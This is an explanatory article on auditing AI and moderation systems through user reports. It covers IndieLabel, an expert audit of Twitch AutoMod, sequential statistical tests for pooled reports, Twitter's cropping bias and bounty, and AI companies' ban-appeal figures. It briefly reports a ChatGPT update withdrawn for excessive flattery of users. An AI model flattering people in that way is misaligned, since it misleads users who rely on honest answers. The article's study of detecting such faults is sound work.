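IndieLabel helps people examine suspicions they already have. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied where these suspicions come from. They first interviewed 23 people for about an hour each, watching them think aloud as they searched Google Images for harmful results. The participants then kept a 14-day diary of potentially harmful behaviour in any algorithm they used. Finally, some of them met in workshops to discuss cases from the diaries.

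The diaries produced 160 reports, about seven per person, on subjects including gender, race, age, body type, disability, religion and politics. The researchers paid each person $5 per report, up to a maximum of $30, so they paid for at most 138 reports. People submitted at least 22 without pay, which suggests that money wasn't their only reason for taking part. The reports included evidence, but they described potential harms, and the researchers had deliberately defined harm broadly, so the total reflects how much people noticed rather than how many faults the algorithms had.

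DeVos and colleagues divide the process into finding an idea for a search, making sense of the results, and trying to limit the harm. Participants' experience of prejudice strongly influenced what they searched for and how they interpreted the results. Talking with others especially helped participants make sense of the results, because someone else might know a harmless explanation or recognise an insult they had missed.

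Recruitment therefore affects what an audit finds. The study had twice as many women as men, even though the researchers invited every man who completed the screening form. Nobody who described themselves as "very conservative" applied. A developer who relied on volunteers like these would probably hear less about faults that mainly affect very conservative users. *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, a study with educators in Hawai'i, makes a related point about the tools.

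According to that paper (2026), researchers have done more to help individual users audit AI than to design tools for particular communities and the harms they experience.

WeAudit, a later platform for auditing generative AI, adds some of the discussion that IndieLabel lacks. Users can work alone or together, and the platform helps them write up what they find. Its designers built it with users and industry practitioners, then tested it with users for three weeks and interviewed practitioners. They found that it helped users notice possible harms and describe them in a form that practitioners could act on. However, these reports don't show how common the harms are.

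*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system closer to everyday use, which collects people's real conversations with language models, along with what they were trying to do and whether they thought it had worked. A community can then look for patterns in its own successes and failures without anyone having to suspect the right problem in advance.

### An expert audit of Twitch

Experts can send far more probes than most users. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, which filters live chat on the streaming site Twitch. They set up private streams and used three bots. One sent messages, another recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and the third received notices of which messages AutoMod had stopped and why.

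The main test used more than 107,000 comments from four existing datasets, in which people or the datasets' designers had labelled each comment as hateful or harmless. With its hate-speech filters at the strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments.

| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real social media comments (SBIC) | 19% | 9% |
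| Text written to fool classifiers (DynaHate) | 41% | 41% |
| Synthetic implicit hate (ToxiGen) | 7% | 2% |
| Real implicit hate (IHC) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked hateful and harmless messages at the same rate, so its decisions did not distinguish between them. Results also vary so much between datasets that the overall figures depend heavily on how much of each dataset is included. The overall figures therefore don't show what share of hate gets through in an ordinary Twitch chat.

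Two smaller tests help explain the failures. In one, the researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group in each message with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The new messages were more offensive, so it was right to block them, but the test shows how much its decisions depended on slurs.

For the other test, the researchers chose 20 sensitive expressions and had the language model GPT-4o put them into educational or empowering sentences. Twitch's guidelines allow certain words in an empowering context, but AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Because these sentences were designed to be difficult, the 16% in the table is a better guide to how often AutoMod blocks harmless messages in general, though many of the messages behind that figure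 also came from difficult datasets.

AutoMod's decisions were at least consistent. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones or changed the order. A user therefore learns more from a single test of AutoMod than from a single test of a chatbot.

Sending so many messages was difficult even for experts. Twitch kept banning the bots although they stayed within its posting rate limits, so the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts. Some messages never reached either of the bots listening for them. Most of these messages contained specific slurs, and the researchers suspect that an earlier filter removed them, though Twitch's documentation doesn't mention one.

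### What experts can measure and what users notice

A Twitch viewer sees the hateful messages that get through but not the ones AutoMod stops, so she can't calculate what share it misses. Shukla and colleagues could, because they sent every message themselves. But their 22% figure depends on other people's judgement of what is hateful, just as IndieLabel depends on the participant's. To address this, Shukla and colleagues counted comments in the SBIC dataset as hateful only when the annotators were unanimous. AutoMod still missed 81% of those comments, and differences of opinion are unlikely to explain that.

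Large samples can also reveal differences that are hard to recognize in individual cases. USC ISI's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google’s AI Tool* reports on a study of millions of tweets and thousands of Wikipedia summaries. When the researchers translated German tweets into English, the German versions scored 8.5% higher for toxicity on average. A German user who compared one comment with its translation could easily attribute such a gap to the wording.

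The gap matters because a small increase in scores can push many comments over the threshold for flagging. Suppose a website flags comments that score 0.70 or more, and 100 English comments reach that score while another 300 score between 0.65 and 0.70. Raising every score by 8.5% would push those 300 over the threshold and quadruple the number of flags. The study found that German speakers could be flagged four times as often as English speakers at Perspective's default threshold. Translation may have softened some insults, but the researchers also found higher scores for German across the larger collection of texts.

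Experts with stored results can also detect changes over time. Hartmann and colleagues report that another team rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving each version a number that researchers could cite, so a user's report about it needs at least a date.

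Users are better placed than researchers to decide what to measure. The Twitch audit covered only English text and four datasets that other researchers had compiled. If members of a forum start using the name of a vegetable as an insult for their Roma neighbours, the insult won't be in any of those datasets, but the neighbours will soon know what it means. IndieLabel has the same limitation because participants can search only the comments in its collection, whereas users doing an everyday audit can test whatever they have just seen.

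Users can also judge how much a mistake matters. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of non-experts who audit public-sector AI, argues that citizens bring their own expectations of fairness to an audit. A streamer can't tell from a recall figure of 22% whether the messages that got through were annoying or drove her regular viewers away.

User audits and expert tests work best in sequence. The IndieLabel participants suggested that Perspective missed veiled hate, and experts could then test that suspicion on thousands of labelled examples. Users could also check an expert's test set for harmless sentences that nobody in their community would write.

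### Perspective API closes

Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests to use Perspective in February 2026, and it isn't directly helping websites move to another service. It says that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

After 31 December, nobody will be able to repeat a user's test on the live classifier. To preserve some of the evidence, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. People could still use a tool like IndieLabel to look for disagreements with these scores, but they could see how changing one word in a comment affects its score only if the altered version was already in the collection.

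Switching to another classifier may not fix these problems. Shukla and colleagues cite an audit of several commercial moderation services, most of which also missed implicit hate and blocked too many reclaimed slurs. General-purpose language models look more promising, since they outperformed AutoMod when the researchers gave them Twitch's guidelines and the same kind of messages.

Before switching to a new toxicity classifier, a website could run the comments from IndieLabel's reports through each candidate and ask some of its own users to judge the results. The public version of IndieLabel, which Stanford researchers released with the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, sends these reports to an open database of AI faults.

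## A statistical test that turns user reports into evidence

A single user report is weak evidence, whether it goes into an open database, as IndieLabel's reports do, or to a company's support desk. Many similar reports are stronger evidence, but the number needed is hard to judge by eye, because anyone who keeps checking a growing pile of reports will eventually find a pattern, even if only by coincidence.

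Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, treat user reports as data for a *sequential hypothesis test*, a statistical test that runs while data are still arriving. The test flags any group that appears in the reports far more often than its base rate predicts. The group might be women over 65, people who received the same batch of a medicine or, for a moderation system, everyone who posted a certain type of image.

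### How the evidence adds up

Let *q* be the group's base rate, here its share of the system's users, and *p* its share of the reports. The *null hypothesis* is that *p* is no more than *βq*, where the organisers choose *β* to set how much over-representation they will tolerate. If *β* is 2 and a group makes up 3% of users, the null hypothesis is true as long as the group makes up no more than 6% of reports.

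The *evidence* is a number that starts at 1. After each report, the organisers multiply it by one of two factors:

1 + *λ*(1 − *βq*) if the report comes from the group

1 − *λβq* if it doesn't

*λ* works like a gambler's stake. A larger *λ* makes the evidence rise faster when the group keeps appearing and fall faster when it doesn't. The organisers may change *λ* as they go, but only based on earlier reports.

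The *stopping rule* is to raise an alert once the evidence reaches 1/*α*, where *α* is the error rate the organisers accept. An error rate of 5% gives a threshold of 20. To test several groups at once, they multiply the threshold by the number of groups. The *error guarantee* is that the probability of ever wrongly flagging a group is at most *α*, however many reports arrive.

Suppose musicians suspect that a photo-sharing app bans people for posting sheet music, and they set up a public form for reporting wrongful bans. Sheet music makes up 1% of uploads, and the musicians set *β* to 2, so the null hypothesis is that at most 2% of ban reports involve it. They choose 20% as the alternative. A report about sheet music is ten times as likely under the alternative (20% against 2%), so it multiplies the evidence by 10. Any other report is slightly less likely (80% against 98%), so it multiplies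 the evidence by about 0.82.

| Report | Picture | Multiply by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sheet music | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Something else | 0.82 | 8.2 |
| 3 | Something else | 0.82 | 6.7 |
| 4 | Sheet music | 10 | 67 |

The evidence passes 20 at the fourth report, so the musicians can raise an alert at a 5% error rate. Any two reports about sheet music among the first nine would be enough, because the other seven only reduce the evidence from 100 to about 24. If sheet music really accounted for 20% of reports, an alert would take about 13 reports on average.

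These multipliers correspond to a *λ* of about 9.2. Dai, Gradu and colleagues cap *λ* at 1, so in their version no single report can double the evidence. The musicians would then need at least five reports about sheet music. Even with *λ* at 1, they would need about 28 reports in total on average.

### Why the musicians can check after every report

An ordinary significance test becomes unreliable if researchers keep checking the results as their data accumulate. If they run the test ten times at the 5% level, they have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. If they never stop checking, a false alarm is practically certain.

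The evidence in a sequential test behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. If exactly 2% of reports involve sheet music, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816, which is 1. If the share is lower, the average is below 1. A gambler who starts with one dollar therefore can't expect to have more than one dollar when she stops, whatever rule she uses to decide when. If she plans to stop as soon as she has 20 dollars, her chance of getting there is at most 5%, because a higher chance would leave her with more than 20 × 0.05, or one dollar, on average.

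This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the term *e-process* for any running measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever the stopping rule. The musicians can check the evidence after every report, stop early, or continue for another year without weakening the guarantee.

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test will detect a real excess. With multipliers of 10 and 0.82, the evidence tends to grow only if more than about 8% of reports involve sheet music. A true share of 5% would violate the null hypothesis but probably never trigger an alert. Dai, Gradu and colleagues deal with this by adjusting *λ* after every report to suit the excess seen so far. They prove that their test will eventually raise an alert if any group exceeds its limit.

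### Heart inflammation and mortgage refusals

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the test on two data sets in which earlier research had already found the harmed groups. One came from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects reports of health problems after vaccination. The researchers replayed reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination in the order VAERS had received them. With 29 groups defined by age and sex and an error rate of 10%, the threshold was 290.

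At a *β* of 2, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241. Raising *β* to 3 delayed these alerts only to 80 and 302 reports. Later studies with more data confirmed that young men were the worst affected group. But when the researchers ran the replay, they already knew that myocarditis was the side effect to look for.

The other data set covered about 183,000 mortgage applicants whom three large US lenders had refused in 2019. An investigation by The Markup had found racial disparities in that year's loan approvals even after accounting for applicants' finances. The researchers counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

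| Who is most likely to report | Average reports to first alert, *β* = 1.2 | Average reports to first alert, *β* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | about 16,400 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | about 10,000 |
| Applicants with the worst finances | 403 | about 4,600 |

The test needed far more reports here than in the vaccine data because the groups were smaller and the differences between them less extreme. It still found groups that lenders had actually treated worse. At a *β* of 1.2, the first group flagged had suffered the harm 65 to 70% more often than average. The test raised alerts soonest when the wrong people were reporting.

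A faster, approximate test shows this danger. With a *β* of 1.6 and the most misleading reporting pattern, it raised an alert after 271 reports on average, compared with 1,688 for the main test. But the groups it flagged had suffered harm only 5% more often than average.

### When excess reports mean excess harm

The error guarantee concerns only who appears in the reports, which depends on both how often a group suffers harm and how readily it reports:

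over-representation = relative risk × relative readiness to report

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Readiness to report is the number of reports divided by the number of harmed people, and relative readiness is the group's readiness divided by that of the whole population. If the group's relative readiness is at most *b*, and its share of reports is at least *β* times its base rate, its relative risk is at least *β*/*b*. For example, if *β* is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. In the invented Tumblr example, over-representation and relative readiness were both 4.7, so the relative risk was 1.

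Dai, Gradu and colleagues also give a condition for estimating the share of a group that suffers harm. Let *t* be how often harmed members of the group report, and *f* how often unharmed members report, both as multiples of the average reporting rate among all users. If *t* is larger than *f*, the share harmed is at least

(*β* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

With a *β* of 1.5, a *t* of 2 and an *f* of 1, at least half the group has suffered harm. This minimum depends heavily on the values assumed for *f* and *t*. If *f* is 1.4, it drops to 17%. For account bans, where most users have nothing to report, *t* could easily be 100, and the minimum would then be about 0.5% even with an *f* of 1.

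The reports alone don't reveal *b*, *t* or *f*. A company could estimate *b* by reviewing a random sample of bans, finding the wrongful ones and checking which of those users had filed a report. Outsiders usually have to guess, so they should say how large *b* would have to be to explain the result away.

### How reports can mislead the test

An outsider may not know the base rate. If sheet music made up 10% of uploads instead of 1%, about 10% of wrongful bans would involve it even if the app treated every picture alike. The musicians' evidence tends to grow when that share is above 8%, so the test would almost certainly raise a false alert eventually. Base rates for age and sex can come from official statistics, although Dai, Gradu and colleagues had to estimate the share of vaccinated people in each combined group by multiplying separate figures for age and sex. Usually only the platform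 has the data for types of image.

A fault that affects everyone equally would not trigger the test, because no group would be over-represented. Most of the wrongful Discord bans of 2026 had nothing to do with grids, so a test for grids could have missed thousands of them. Finding such a fault requires comparing the total number of reports with the number in earlier months.

A few people may also write most of the reports. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied comments from doctors in a US hospital system about software that writes up their appointments. Only 55 of 470 doctors left written comments, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467. A cluster of 67 complaints about sleep medicine seems to come from a single specialist. The software may be bad at sleep medicine, or that doctor may just comment a lot.

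Repeated reports from one person violate the assumption behind the multipliers, as hourly view counts did in the TikTok study. If one violinist reported the same ban twice, the musicians' evidence could pass 20. Counting each person once would prevent this but would not correct for a group whose members report more readily.

Publicity can change who reports even when the system hasn't changed, which drug safety researchers call *notoriety bias*. In *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026) examined reports to US regulators about semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy. Panic attacks rose from 6.7 of every 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42 of every 10,000 in 2023–2024. European regulators began a widely noticed review of the drug's psychiatric effects in July 2023.

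Over the whole period, the odds that a report concerned a panic attack were 2.8 times as high for semaglutide as for a similar drug, after adjustment for age, sex and the reason for treatment. When the analysis was limited to reports received before July 2023, the ratio fell to 1.4 and was no longer statistically significant. Clinical trials and comparative studies of patients found no consistent increase in panic attacks or anxiety. Publicity may not explain the whole rise, because the drug's users also changed over these years, but a test that didn't account for publicity could easily have produced a false alarm.

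A viral post about sheet music could have the same effect on the musicians' form. The safest evidence would be reports that arrived before the post. Those reports exist only if someone was already collecting them, which is a strong reason to set up a reporting system before a scandal.

Coordinated false reports are an even simpler problem. Two people who falsely reported bans over sheet music could trigger the musicians' alert by themselves. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes publishing each finding with the number of forged records it would withstand. The method is for leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes, but the same arithmetic works for reports. The organisers divide the evidence by the largest factor by which one forged report could increase it, and count how many times they can do this before the evidence falls below the threshold.

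One such division would reduce the musicians' evidence from 67 to 6.7, so their alert would not withstand a single forged report. To withstand ten, the alert would need evidence of 20 × 10¹⁰, which would take about 90 reports if 20% of genuine reports involved sheet music.

In replays of 1.8 million votes from the site Chatbot Arena, Khosravi and Huo found that a few hundred rigged votes could make standard methods certify a false ranking. Their own method remained valid, and its rankings of clearly different models held up against about 2,000 forged votes. By contrast, the test in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) assumes a fixed limit on contamination at every step. If a forum sent fifty people to a reporting form in one evening, their reports would exceed that limit.

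The organisers can also mislead themselves by choosing a hypothesis after reading the reports. Suppose they could describe pictures by 1,000 unrelated features, each present in 2% of reports. In any four reports, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one feature appeared twice. Someone who looked for a common feature and then ran the test on the same four reports would nearly always get evidence of at least 67.

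If the musicians had listed all 1,000 features beforehand, they could have tested them together with a threshold of 20,000. Because the evidence multiplies with each report, the higher threshold would add only about 23 reports to the average wait if one feature really accounted for 20% of reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues likewise found that correcting for many groups delayed alerts only slightly. If nobody thought to list a feature, as probably happened with grids on Discord, the organisers can use the old reports to form the suspicion, but they must then set the evidence back to 1 and count only new reports.

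### Who collects the reports and what happens next

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe how to build a reporting system around such a test. People affected by a particular AI system would report their experiences, an organisation would pool the reports over time, and certain results would lead to action. They argue that without such a system, developers hear mainly about faults that make entertaining posts. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after about a week because users had posted many examples of its excessive flattery on social media. A fault that affects only a few people may never attract such attention.

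The company that runs the AI system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider could collect the reports. The company can check its own records and fix the fault, but it can also ignore or hide the findings. A hospital that uses an AI product can change how its staff use it and press the supplier for improvements. An outsider such as a charity or regulator can apply public or legal pressure, but it has little data beyond the reports, and charities often struggle to pay for such work long term. For account bans, an outsider could sensibly collect the reports while the platform publishes the base rates.

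The form's questions depend on its purpose. The test by Dai, Gradu and colleagues needs only the reporter's group, while the hospital's doctors described each mistake in their own words. A form about bans has to be open to people who no longer have an account. It should ask for the date of the ban, the rule the platform cited and the last few uploads before it asks what the user thinks went wrong. It should not begin by asking about sheet music, because that will attract people who posted some.

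The organisers also need to decide in advance what will happen after an alert. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing these complaints together, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. VAERS staff look for patterns across reports, and an unusually high number of reports of one side effect can lead to further research and public warnings. For the photo-sharing app, an alert could require the company to review a random sample of bans that involved sheet music.

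Some reports deserve attention without any statistics. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the developers of another AI tool for writing medical notes linked each of 107 comments to an investigation. Some investigations led to a fix, and others showed that a doctor had misunderstood a feature. One problem needed longer research because one patient's data was mixed with another's. A developer should investigate a report like that immediately, even if only one user makes it.

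### Trials on live AI systems

Dai, Raji and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that, as far as they knew, no public system of this kind for AI was in mainstream use. No one appears to have published a trial of the test on user reports about a live AI system. The hospital study used real reports, but the researchers grouped them afterwards and did not run a sequential test. Mandatory reporting of AI incidents was also still narrow in May 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), and nobody in the EU had a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

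Some researchers use social media posts instead. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts posts about harm from AI into categories, which can reveal a problem as soon as people choose to write about it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a live trial. It applies sequential tests to a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and has a public website with daily updates. The software sorts posts into topics, and the test raises an alert if a topic's share rises more than 5% above its past average. Because the test compares each topic with its own history, the researchers don't need to know how common the topic is among all ChatGPT users.

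The researchers replayed 137,154 posts from a three-year period to see when the test would have detected a rise in posts about using ChatGPT for therapy. The earliest alert came on 29 October 2024, about five months after OpenAI released GPT-4o and months before the company publicly acknowledged any effect on users' emotional health. The researchers chose the therapy topic knowing that it had become important, so the result shows that the increase was detectable, but not that anyone would have identified it at the time. More posts about therapy also don't necessarily mean more harm, since many of the people posting said ChatGPT had helped them.

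The researchers can add topics as new concerns emerge, but the guaranteed limit on false alarms then covers only the period since the latest change. If they revised the list every month, the chance of a false alarm over a year could be much higher than the 10% they set for each version. The choice of topics also mattered more than the statistics. When they used topics the software had derived from the forum's first 16 weeks, the test never raised an alert about therapy, even when therapy was the only topic they monitored.

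## What companies do with users' findings

An alert from a reporting system changes nothing until someone who controls the AI system acts on it, and outsiders seldom see whether anyone does. Twitter's image cropping is an exception, because the company published much of what it did after users complained. The cropping software only chose which part of a large photograph to show in a tweet's preview and did not moderate content, but users tested it much as they test moderation systems.

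From January 2018, Twitter used a *saliency model* to choose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. The model had learned from eye-tracking records where people look first in a picture. It scored every part of the photograph, and Twitter centred the preview on the highest-scoring point. If two people stood far apart, the preview might show only one of them.

On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that Twitter's image preview favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), users then tried pictures of people of different races, genders and ages, and the most popular tests got hundreds of thousands of likes and retweets.

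Twitter replied on 1 October 2020 in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*. The company said it had tested the model before launch with 200 pairs of faces for each comparison, such as white and Black or male and female, and had found no racial or gender bias. It admitted that it should have published the test at the time.

Twitter's test of 200 pairs was too small to be reassuring. If the model really chose white faces over Black ones 54% of the time, a test that size had only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Twitter would have needed about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance.

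### What Twitter found when it tested again

Three Twitter employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, ran a much larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They used photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records many people's gender and ethnic group. For each pair of groups, they joined two randomly chosen photographs side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point, repeating this 10,000 times. The percentages below are calculated from Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), which gives the results as differences from an even split.

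| Comparison | Favoured group | How often the model chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The users were right that the model favoured white faces, but the viral examples made the effect look much larger than it was. Someone who posted a single pair had a 46% chance of seeing the model choose the Black person's face, and people had little reason to share those results.

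Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point, which applies only to their own collection of photographs. The 10,000 pairs reused the same pictures many times, including just 213 of white women. If the model in effect gave each photograph a fixed score, the standard error for a claim about similar photographs in general would be roughly

√((*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₂))

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of photographs in the two groups. That makes the margin about 4.5 points for the comparison of women and about 3 points for the comparison of men. The seven-point gap between white and Black women is still convincing, but the two-point gap between men could be an accident of which photographs were in the collection.

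One user had found the opposite in 2020. In 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs on a plain white background, the model favoured Black faces. With so few trials, the margin of error is about ten points, so the result may have been chance. But Yee and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right, because most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds and the model may respond to contrast. That would favour light skin on a dark background and dark skin on a light one.

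Yee and colleagues also scored each photograph without joining it to another. The preference for white men then became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank, so the rest of the picture affected the result. They call the contrast explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the disparity.

The way Twitter used the scores made small differences matter more. If one face scored 0.51 and another 0.49, the preview would always show the first and never the second. Choosing between them at random, in proportion to their scores, would have shown each about half the time.

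Users had also complained that some previews centred on women's chests or legs. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, choosing tall pictures in which more than one area had a high score. In each group, at most three crops missed the head, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. This is good evidence that the problem was not common, but it may still have occurred in rare cases.

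Twitter decided to let people crop their own pictures rather than try to adjust the model until it treated the groups equally. In March 2021 it began testing full-size previews on phones, and by 19 May, when it published the study, it had introduced them for everyone's standard-shaped photographs. The remedy had taken eight months and was still incomplete. Twitter didn't need to settle exactly how large the bias was, because removing the automatic crop dealt with both complaints, but a platform can't remove its abuse filters so easily.

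### A one-week bounty and the end of the team

Twitter then offered outsiders prizes for finding faults its own study had missed. It applied the idea of a *bug bounty*, a reward that companies offer to people who report security flaws, to bias. Between 30 July and 6 August 2021, anyone could examine the cropping model's code and submit an assessment. The five prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500.

The winner, Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss university EPFL, showed that the model preferred young, slim and lighter-skinned faces. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* reports that the second and third prizes went to entries about a bias against white or grey hair and a preference for English over Arabic script. Another winning entry found that the model seldom chose people in wheelchairs. Yee and colleagues had tested only race and gender, so the entrants quickly found faults that the company's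 own study had not covered.

Judging the entries was harder than judging security flaws, because people disagree more about what counts as harmful than about whether a hacker can break into a system. Twitter's scoring rules gave extra points for faults that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged work on small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harm. Twitter's staff added honourable mentions for important entries that had scored too low to win.

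Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team, hoped to make the competition permanent, though Twitter (2021) had called it "a one-off challenge" in the rules. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk completed his purchase of the company, Twitter laid off all but one member of the team, according to a former member quoted by Gizmodo (2022). Twitter had depended on those few people to investigate complaints like Madland's.

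According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation (OPSI), a group called Bias Buccaneers organised further bounties with companies including Microsoft. Humane Intelligence later announced a series of ten bounties, the first with $10,000 in prizes. Independent organisers can keep running bounties after layoffs at one company, but they rely on that company to change its own software.

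### Why product teams want users' help and struggle to use it

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people at nine technology companies for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*. All 12 had already asked users to help test AI products. Eleven also worked with the researchers to design an audit report and two ways of running audits, one led by developers and the other by users.

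The interviewees gave three main reasons for involving users. Some harms are hard to define without asking the people who experience them, and developers overlook faults outside their own culture or language. Five interviewees also wanted to quote users in arguments with colleagues. One said that managers paid far more attention to users' bad experiences than to a data scientist's graphs.

The same companies wanted numbers before they would act. A product manager told one practitioner that bringing "a complex story" instead of a percentage was "distracting and counterproductive". All 12 practitioners said they needed clear measurements to persuade leaders and other colleagues, but averaging users' reports can hide the most useful one. If 99 people see nothing wrong with a sentence and the hundredth recognises an insult against her community, a majority vote discards her report, even though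 the team asked users to find such problems.

Eight interviewees said their companies paid more attention to some users than to others. One expected the business team to prioritize a complaint from a large group of researchers at a major institution over the same complaint from one person at a community college, and called this a matter of "yelling power". Another described a vicious cycle in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before approving studies with a new group, but nobody had collected it because the company hadn't treated the group as users.

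Six interviewees worried about publicity. One team had invited people to test its models, and some of them turned the worst results into a story for social media instead of reporting them to the company. Another interviewee thought the report they were designing would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". Privacy rules also often prevent companies from collecting the information about race or disability that would show whose experience a report represents.

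These 12 people can't show how common each obstacle is. They all worked in the US, mostly for large companies, and cared enough about the subject to volunteer for the study. Three did this work on their own initiative, outside their official duties. Teams with less interest in users' reports probably find it even harder to act on them.

### Where chatbot users can report a mistake

By late 2026 the large AI companies had several ways to receive outside reports, but few suited users whom a moderation system had wrongly flagged.

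| Channel | Does it take reports of wrongful flags? | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's feedback button | Yes | No totals with the feature |
| Anthropic's ban appeals | Yes, for bans | Half-yearly totals |
| Anthropic's form for blocked security work | Yes, for cybersecurity | No totals on the form |
| OpenAI's ban appeals | Yes, for bans | No outcomes on the help page |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Not listed in its scope | None in the announcement |
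| Google's AI bounty | Content problems are out of scope | Total rewards paid |

Anthropic's routes cover the most kinds of mistake. A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, a user who has received a mistaken warning can email the company, and members of a suspended organisation can request a review. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form is for people whose legitimate security work keeps triggering blocks, though the company warns that its classifiers may still block approved work.

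OpenAI also lets people appeal against a ban, through a link in the notification email or an online form. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user who lost an account on 5 June says they got an automated rejection. Support replied that they should appeal again. In another thread, *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a user got an account back, and OpenAI said in an email that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. The user had noticed that many complaints dated from 25 and 26 June, when OpenAI acknowledged a problem in its abuse and fraud detection. The shared dates are a good reason to suspect a connection, though they don't prove one.

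The bounties mostly reward people who find ways past a safeguard. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as attacks that hijack an AI agent. It covers ways of evading account bans but doesn't list wrongful bans, although OpenAI may consider other flaws that directly harm users if there is a clear fix. Google's programme excludes jailbreaks and other content-related issues. According to SecurityWeek, Google wants researchers to report these but doesn't think a bounty is the right way to handle them. Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products.

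Users also report mistakes publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share software and track its faults. SC Media (2026) counts more than 30 complaints there in April about wrongful policy flags in Claude Code. Unlike a private appeal form, a public tracker lets people see whether others have had the same problem.

### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals for the first half of the year. The table compares these with the same figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and with late 2025 totals that the banned users' campaign No AI Lockout reproduces from Anthropic's website. The *overturn rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer reverses, estimated here by dividing successful appeals by all appeals.

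| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and the overturn rate more than tripled. The software may have made more mistakes, or reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. One faulty rule that banned many people at once could also explain both increases. The totals don't include the reason for each ban, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

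They also leave the number of wrongful bans very uncertain. About 3.5% of banned users appealed. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 mistakes in the first half of 2026. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million. The second figure is probably much too high, since someone who created hundreds of accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans would narrow the range.

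### An appeal that failed until the case became public

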